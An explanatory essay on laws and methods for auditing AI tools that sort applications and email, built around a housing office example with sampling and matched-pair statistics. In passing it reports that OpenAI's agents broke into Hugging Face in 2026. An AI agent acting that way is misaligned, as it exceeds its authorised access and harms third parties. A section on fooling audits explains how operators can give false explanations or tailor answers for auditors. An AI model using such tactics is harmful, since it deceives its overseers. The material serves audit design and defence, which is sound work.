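The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates some AI by its purpose. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, and prioritising emergency calls or emergency patients. High-risk systems must generate logs automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of its role.

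The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here.

Under these rules, an applicant whom a screening tool ranked last would learn that the employer used AI, and could ask what role it had in her rejection. The tenant probably wouldn't be told about the AI or be able to ask about its role, because sorting repair emails doesn't decide who is eligible for a service, and the Act also exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work. The same assistant would be high-risk if it sorted calls to the fire brigade.

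New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its law on hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer that uses automated scoring to choose among candidates must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice doesn't include the candidate's score.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, it is

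impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, although American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median instead of the selection rate.

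This measure can miss disparities at the top of a ranking. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if those 50 men have the 50 highest scores and the recruiter reads only the first 50 applications, the recruiter reads none from women. An exposure measure would show this disparity.

The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, separately and in combination, and not age or disability. The law doesn't apply if an employer treats the score as one factor among several and doesn't give it more weight than the others.

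### Britain's record for Consult

Britain requires central government departments to describe certain algorithmic tools in a public register. DSIT's entry for Consult, the tool that sorts consultation responses, names the model (GPT-4o), sets out each step from reading the answers to tagging them, and lists the known risks. One is a legal concern about how to use AI while making sure that officials properly read and consider every response.

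According to the entry, the tool makes no decisions, so "no appeals process exists". Anyone with a complaint has to go to the department that ran the consultation. This is reasonable if officials read the responses themselves, but someone whose point never got a theme is unlikely to know that it was left out. The entry also states that Consult produces a reason each time it assigns an answer to a theme. A department could therefore show respondents how the tool had tagged their answers and why, but nothing in the entry provides for this.

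The entry dates from 14 May 2025 and lists no later updates. It describes Consult as a tool in early development with a limited number of test users, but departments have since used it on tens of thousands of real responses. A register like this helps journalists and researchers who know what to look for, if someone keeps it current.

British social media users also have weaker rights than those in the EU. In *Shadow bans*, Horten (2024) points out that the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on platforms, lacks the DSA's procedural safeguards. A platform may therefore say nothing to a user in Leeds about a demotion that it would have to explain to a user in Amsterdam.

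### Spammers and free speech

Techdirt, an American technology site, objected to the Mekić ruling because it makes sites explain themselves to trolls. Notices can also help spammers evade filters. The DSA therefore exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the notice requirement, but Leerssen considers this exception too rigid. It doesn't cover political spam or truthful advertising spam, and new accounts get the same rights as those that have existed for years. An older EU law on business users lets platforms withhold explanations from repeat offenders.

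Leerssen suggests separating the notice from the explanation. In sensitive cases, a platform could tell users that it has restricted them without saying what triggered the filter. That notice would have let Mekić object on the first day. It would still alert a spammer, but the case for complete secrecy depends largely on platforms' own claims about their security. When the Dutch appeal judges checked X's claims against the notes, the only security argument that persuaded them was the one about exact times.

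In the United States, the First Amendment is another obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms moderate posts and required them to explain their decisions to users. Florida's law covered shadowbans by name. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws applied to. But the majority also said that when a platform uses its own content standards to decide what a feed shows and in what order, it makes expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. The majority didn't decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave.

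This is close to Leerssen's line between demotion and ordinary ranking, but the legal consequence is the opposite. When a platform demotes a post under its own rules, EU law requires it to tell the author, while in the United States such a demotion is the platform's best claim to be exercising free speech. European authors get no notice when a platform ranks posts by predicted clicks, and that kind of ranking may have a weaker claim to protection in the United States. American courts still have to decide when a state's notice requirements burden a platform's speech too heavily. A city housing office couldn't rely on this free speech defence, because the First Amendment limits governments rather than protecting them.

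## How to audit for suppression that leaves no decision

The housing office can find out whose emails it never reads before anyone sues, because it already holds most of the evidence. Suppose it gets 90 emails a day. Officers open the 50 that the assistant ranks highest, and newer mail pushes the other 40 out of sight. In a year of 250 working days, nobody opens 10,000 of the 22,500 emails. An audit has to find out how many of those 10,000 mattered, who sent them, and whether they went unread because of the ranking.

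Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sorts mail on a much larger scale and describes its tools in the same public register that covers Consult. *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that checks about 2 million messages a month from people on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for signs of a risk of harm. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* covers a tool that reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day and lists people who may need urgent help. Staff handle the remaining mail in the usual way. Neither tool decides anyone's benefits, and both entries list appeals as "N/A".

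### Log everything that arrives

The office first needs a log of every email that came in, including those the spam filter caught. For each email, the log should record when it arrived, its score and tag, the version of the model and its instructions, the email's place in the list whenever an officer looked, and when someone opened it. The office should also save every digest, since the assistant may write a different one if asked again.

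The log has to start before the first filter because losses compound from one filter to the next. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of electronic-evidence specialists, gives the example of a legal search in which keywords find 50 per cent of the relevant documents and software then finds 70 per cent of those. The whole search finds 35 per cent, but someone who tested only the software would report 70 per cent.

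DWP's letter scanner deletes the data it uses to classify each letter. This protects privacy, but an auditor can't later check the data the model used. Each result still has a reference number that links it to the scanned letter. The housing office could similarly keep reference numbers, scores and tags in its log and leave the emails in the mail system.

### Define being heard

The office should write down what counts as being heard before anyone sees the results. "Opened" is too weak a test, because an officer can mark an email as read from a two-line topic. "Answered" doesn't work either, because it would count automatic replies and leave out emails that an officer read and properly decided needed no action.

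A workable definition is that someone with the authority to act saw the important facts within five working days. For the tenant, those facts are the mould, the child's cough and the two earlier letters. An email that an officer saw only in the digest would pass if the digest included those facts. Coverage scores can help the auditor pick which digests to check, but a person has to judge whether they include the important facts. The office also needs to define "important", for example as an email that an officer would have acted on if she had read it in time.

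### Sample the discard pile

American lawyers estimate what a filter missed by reading a random sample of what it set aside, a well-tested method. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents, and the keywords or software used to find them may set aside millions that nobody reads. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois defined the documents set aside as the "null set" and the fraction of them that are relevant as "elusion". The drug company objected that sampling the null set to estimate elusion would be expensive, but it offered no evidence, and the judge found the sampling reasonable and proportionate.

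Suppose the housing office checks 300 of its 10,000 hidden emails, picked at random, and finds that 6 are important. That is 2 per cent, which suggests it missed about 200 important emails in total. Another sample might have contained more or fewer, so the 95 per cent range is roughly 90 to 430. The office can now help the 6 senders it found, but it doesn't know who the others are.

If the sample contains no important emails, the office may still have missed some. If 100 of the 10,000 were important, a random sample of 300 would miss them all about one time in twenty, so the office can rule out only numbers much above 100. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* warns that random sampling becomes more burdensome as relevant documents become rarer. If one hidden email in 1,000 described a threat to life, a sample of 300 would probably miss them all,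 and the office would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. It could sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where near misses are likely, as long as it adjusts its estimate for this and still draws some emails from the bottom of the ranking.

Sampling only the discard pile misses the mistakes people make with the emails they do read. In an antitrust case about chicken, Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered a wider test. It took 500 random documents that reviewers had judged relevant, 500 that they had judged irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had set aside. The producing side mixed them together, and a lawyer who knew the case judged each one without knowing which pile it came from. Then

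recall = relevant found ÷ (relevant found + relevant but dismissed + relevant but unread)

where each number is an estimate for the whole pile.

Suppose the housing officers acted on 5,000 of the 12,500 emails they opened and closed the other 7,500. An audit that checks only the discard pile would put recall at 5,000 ÷ 5,200, or 96 per cent. If a blind check finds that 90 per cent of the emails they acted on and 10 per cent of those they closed were important, recall is 4,500 ÷ (4,500 + 750 + 200), or 83 per cent. In this example, the officers dismissed 750 important emails and the assistant hid 200, so changing the software would address only the smaller loss.

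The difference can be larger. In an invented example from ACEDS, recall falls from 76 to 37 per cent with the wider sample. ACEDS also quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which recall was 100 per cent based on a sample of the discard pile and 64 per cent based on a blind sample of the whole collection. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, advises plaintiffs, and they usually want more documents, but two American courts have recently rejected proposals to sample only the discard pile.

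DWP reports a recall of 79.7 per cent and a precision of 15.3 per cent for its message tool in 2024. For every 1,000 urgent messages, the tool would correctly flag about 800, miss about 200 and raise about 4,400 false alarms. But staff created the training labels by checking only messages that contained certain keywords, so an urgent message without those words could be labelled "not urgent". If DWP measured recall against labels of the same kind, the true figure may be lower, and measuring the gap would require checking a random sample of all messages.

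DWP monitors the tool's accuracy and precision on a dashboard. Accuracy is a poor guide because about 1 per cent of the messages in the development data were urgent, so a tool that flagged nothing would be 99 per cent accurate. Staff check the letter scanner's daily list of vulnerable people, but the list omits anyone the scanner missed. Before launch, developers tested the scanner on at least 15 made-up documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters, and it made no errors. Even if the made-up documents were realistic, 15 correct answers are compatible with missing up to 18 per cent of letters on a theme.

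### Submit matched pairs

The 6 important emails in the sample are too few to compare groups of senders. If 4 of them came from people writing in their second language, that could easily be chance. The office can get more evidence from a paired test on its old emails.

The number it needs depends on the size of the gap it wants to detect. Suppose the assistant tags a share p₁ of one group's emails "urgent" and a share p₂ of the other's. The number of independent emails needed in each group is

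n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from setting the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent and the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real gap of the chosen size four times in five. To detect a difference between 60 and 50 per cent, the office needs about 385 emails per group. To detect a difference between 60 and 58 per cent, it needs about 9,500 per group, or 19,000 in all, which is most of a year's mail. A two-point gap could still matter, because if half of the year's emails came from second-language writers, about 225 of those emails would lose an "urgent" tag.

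The formula is for two separate groups of emails. In a paired test, the office needs fewer complaints because the differences between them cancel out. If one pair in five gets different tags, about 155 complaints would be enough to detect the ten-point gap and about 3,900 to detect the two-point gap.

Reusing templates increases the number of emails needed again. Suppose an auditor writes separate templates for each group and makes ten emails from each by changing the address and date. If the tags on emails from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the auditor needs about 2,100 emails per group instead of 385. With 20 templates per group, no number of copies would be enough, because at that correlation the copies can never count as more than 40 independent emails. Using the same templates in both groups helps, but the effect of clumsy English may differ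 between a complaint about mould and one about noise. The office has an archive of real complaints, so it doesn't need templates.

### Randomise a small share of the order

A reader who finds an important email in the discard pile knows that the office missed it, but not what an officer would have done if it had been higher on the list. To find out, the office could pick 2 of the 40 hidden emails at random each day and put them on the first screen without marking them. This takes much less of the officers' attention than a holdout that switches off ranking, and gives about 500 test cases a year.

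If officers act on many of these emails, the ranking is keeping people from getting a response. If they close nearly all of them, including ones that a blind reader calls important, ranking the emails higher won't help on its own. The test also provides feedback that the assistant normally lacks. It usually gets feedback only on emails it already ranked highly, which can't reveal its mistakes about the others.

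The two promoted emails displace two others, so the office should never displace an email tagged as an emergency, and should record which ones it moved down. Each hidden email would have a 5 per cent chance of promotion on its first day. This is useful for measurement but unlikely to help a particular tenant with an urgent problem, such as a sick child.

### Give senders a receipt

The automatic reply that tells tenants about the software could also serve as a receipt, with a reference number and a date by which to expect an answer. More importantly, the system should send the tenant a second notice if nobody has opened the email after five working days. The tenant would then know that the silence isn't a refusal, and could ring the office or get help from an advice charity.

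Receipts would also help an auditor check whether the log is complete. An advice charity could collect reference numbers from a hundred tenants' receipts and ask the auditor to find them in the log. If some were missing, any sample drawn from the log would be unreliable.

A receipt can't show that anyone read the email properly. Officers under pressure to avoid the second notice could open every email briefly without reading it, which is another reason not to treat "opened" as "heard". Many people who get the notice will write again, giving officers more email to handle.

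### How an operator can fool an audit

If the tenant asks why the email was tagged "not urgent", the answer might be that it didn't mention a date. That may be true and still hide the real rule. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. They prove that a single explanation can never expose such a rule, because the operator can invent an innocent rule that gives the same result for this person and present it as the reason. The person can check that the explanation fits their own case, but not that the operator applies it to everyone.

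Comparing two cases can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer turns someone away for their shoes but lets in someone else wearing the same shoes, the shoes weren't the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases that match on every legitimate feature but get different results an "incoherent pair". They looked for such pairs in models trained on German credit records. Changing four sensitive features together changed the decision in 4.25 per cent of pairs, but changing only the feature for sex and marital status did so in 0.27 per cent. They conclude that a user would need to test between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99 per cent confident of finding an incoherent one. (Their detection rates imply that these numbers give 99.9 per cent confidence, and that about 110 to 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99 per cent.) The office could run that many tests overnight, but a tenant could not, and an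 operator can block anyone who sends too many queries.

An operator that recognises the auditor can also improve what the auditor sees and nothing else. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal documents about Meta's public library of advertisements, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. According to the documents, they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta denies that this was misleading, because it also deleted the ads from its platforms. Even so, those searches no longer gave a fair picture of the ads that nobody had searched for.

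A company may need to give very few false answers to pass an audit of its AI model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers an audit of 400 cases, half from each of two groups. If the gap between the groups is one percentage point over the limit, the company can pass by changing 2 answers. Planting 5 cases whose true answers the auditor already knows would catch the company only about 2 per cent of the time.

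Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the 400 cases among 2,000. The company has to commit to its answers to all 2,000 before the auditor looks up the 400, using a cryptographic method that hides from the company which cases the auditor chose. By their formula, the company could then pass 95 per cent of the time by changing 220 answers, and the auditor would catch it with the 5 planted cases about 37 per cent of the time. But the formula gives a number of changes that is enough, and fewer might also be enough, so the protection may be weaker than this. The protection was also weak in one of their experiments, where the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of cases.

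An auditor's reference cases must also stay secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. The audited body shouldn't pick the sample either. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that it can assemble a sample that looks representative and passes when the full data would fail. Larger samples make this harder.

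The housing office has a simpler defence against its vendor, because its log contains the scores used to sort the real mail. An auditor can sample these scores later, when it is too late to change how the assistant treated anyone. In a matched-pair test, the auditor can mix in old emails with logged scores. If their scores change, the vendor has either updated the model or treated the test differently. Both checks work only if the vendor can't edit the log.

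The auditor may also be dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that gets one of several auditors to submit false results. In its method, the honest auditors compare each new report with earlier rounds. A housing office probably can't afford several auditors, but it can at least choose the auditor itself rather than let the vendor choose.

### What each level of access allows

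An auditor's access limits what the audit can find. The table shows what an auditor could do in the housing case.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Test emails and the replies to them | Whether some kinds of email get slower replies | Where an email got stuck, and what happened to other people's |
| Data-level | The office's logs and digests, and the assistant itself | How many important emails went unread, and which names or wording lower a score | Why the model gives those scores |
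| Inside | The vendor's model, training data and documents | What the model learned from, and sometimes whether the vendor is faking its answers | What officers did with the list, unless the office also shares its logs |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and see outputs. A black-box test can find a failure but can't prove that there are none, and it gives little idea of the cause. White-box access lets an auditor study the model's internal calculations. The paper's own term, "outside-the-box" access, covers documents, code, data and details of how an organisation uses the system.

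DWP's message tool supports their point about documents. An outsider could send it thousands of test messages without learning that staff had labelled only messages with certain keywords, but DWP discloses this in two sentences of its public entry. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because such access provides evidence about the system in use. These positions are compatible, since documents can suggest where to look for a problem and tests can show whether it is real.

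The usual terms for levels of access are confusing for an office that uses another company's model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls such an office's access "grey-box" because the office has the logs and instructions but not the model. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's internals, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts logs as outside-the-box. A contract should therefore list the records an auditor will get instead of relying on a term like "grey-box".

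Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one kind of access can replace another. They trained programs to act as auditors and varied the programs' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. More queries and larger programs improved estimates of the gap between two groups more than a deeper view of the model did. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input.

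On this evidence, the housing office should test more emails if it wants to know whether the assistant treats groups equally, and ask for the vendor's model only if it suspects cheating. But for these two tasks, Goyal and colleagues used small models they had trained themselves, and the trade-off may be different for a large language model that reads email.

The audited company often decides how much access auditors get. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They were limited to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A public office can avoid this by writing the auditor's access into the contract before it buys the assistant.

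### Privacy, workload and who decides what mattered

Tenants write to a housing office about illness, debt and violence, and they don't expect an auditor to read their emails. The office can limit the intrusion by having its own staff, who may already see the mail, read the discard sample. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests giving each auditor only the access their task requires and keeping the most sensitive material in a "clean room" with no outside network and no data exports. An outside statistician might need only scores, tags and reference numbers, while one person in the clean room checks a few full emails. Casper and colleagues add confidentiality contracts and rules against conflicts of interest, which financial auditors already have.

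A small office can manage this work. Reading 300 hidden emails a year takes 10 hours at two minutes each. Reading a sample of 200 emails that officers opened adds nearly 7 hours, and a second reader doubles the total to about 33 hours. Reading 25 hidden emails a month would reveal a fault sooner than reading all 300 in December. The paired test mostly takes computer time, but someone has to check that the altered emails still make sense.

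Telling people how the assistant sorts mail could lead them to game it. If people learned from a receipt that emails mentioning a child score higher, many would start mentioning one, and emails from those who didn't know to do so would rank even lower. The receipt should therefore leave out the scoring formula, which the auditor can see in confidence.

The hardest choice is who should decide which hidden emails were important. An officer who knows that an email came from the discard pile may be reluctant to find that the office missed something, and the vendor has a stronger reason to deny it. A tenants' group might count every unanswered complaint as important. If one reader finds 4 important emails in the sample of 300 and another finds 9, the estimate for the whole pile is 133 or 300, and the usual margin of error doesn't account for this disagreement.

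The chicken case offers a partial solution. The producing side could have its own lawyer judge which documents were relevant, but had to show the other side every relevant document in the sample unless it was privileged. If the two sides still disagreed, a neutral expert called a special master decided. Gilbert's order describes a recall of 70 to 80 per cent as consistent with a good search, but says that the number alone doesn't settle whether the search was good, because missing a few crucial documents is worse than missing many duplicates. The housing office could have an officer and an adviser from a tenants' charity judge the emails separately, without knowing which pile each email came from, and publish how often they disagreed. The adviser would need the tenants' permission or copies with names and addresses removed.

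### Who could audit a personal assistant

Someone who uses an assistant for private mail can check it by reading 100 of the messages it left out last month. If none of those mattered, up to about 3 per cent of all the messages it leaves out might still matter. This can help her catch a missed letter from the hospital, but one person's mail comes from too few strangers to show whether the assistant disadvantages some kinds of sender.

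Researchers could audit AI Inbox by sending matched emails to test accounts. AI Inbox uses a person's contacts and past messages, so the researchers would first have to invent both for hundreds of new accounts, and the results might still not apply to real people.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that no single party has a complete view of a complex AI system, and that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. Users could pool what they see, but their mail includes messages from people who haven't agreed to share them. A program on each user's computer could run the matched pairs and send researchers only the totals, provided the company allowed the program to query the assistant.

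A sender can't audit the personal AI assistant that handles a reader's email, because the sender doesn't know whether the reader has one. A receipt would tell a stranger whether and when someone had opened a private email, which many people would reasonably refuse to reveal. The company that runs the assistant could randomise a small share of its choices across millions of inboxes and report which kinds of sender gained readers. The EU's data-access rules for researchers don't cover email, so outsiders can't use them to demand this.
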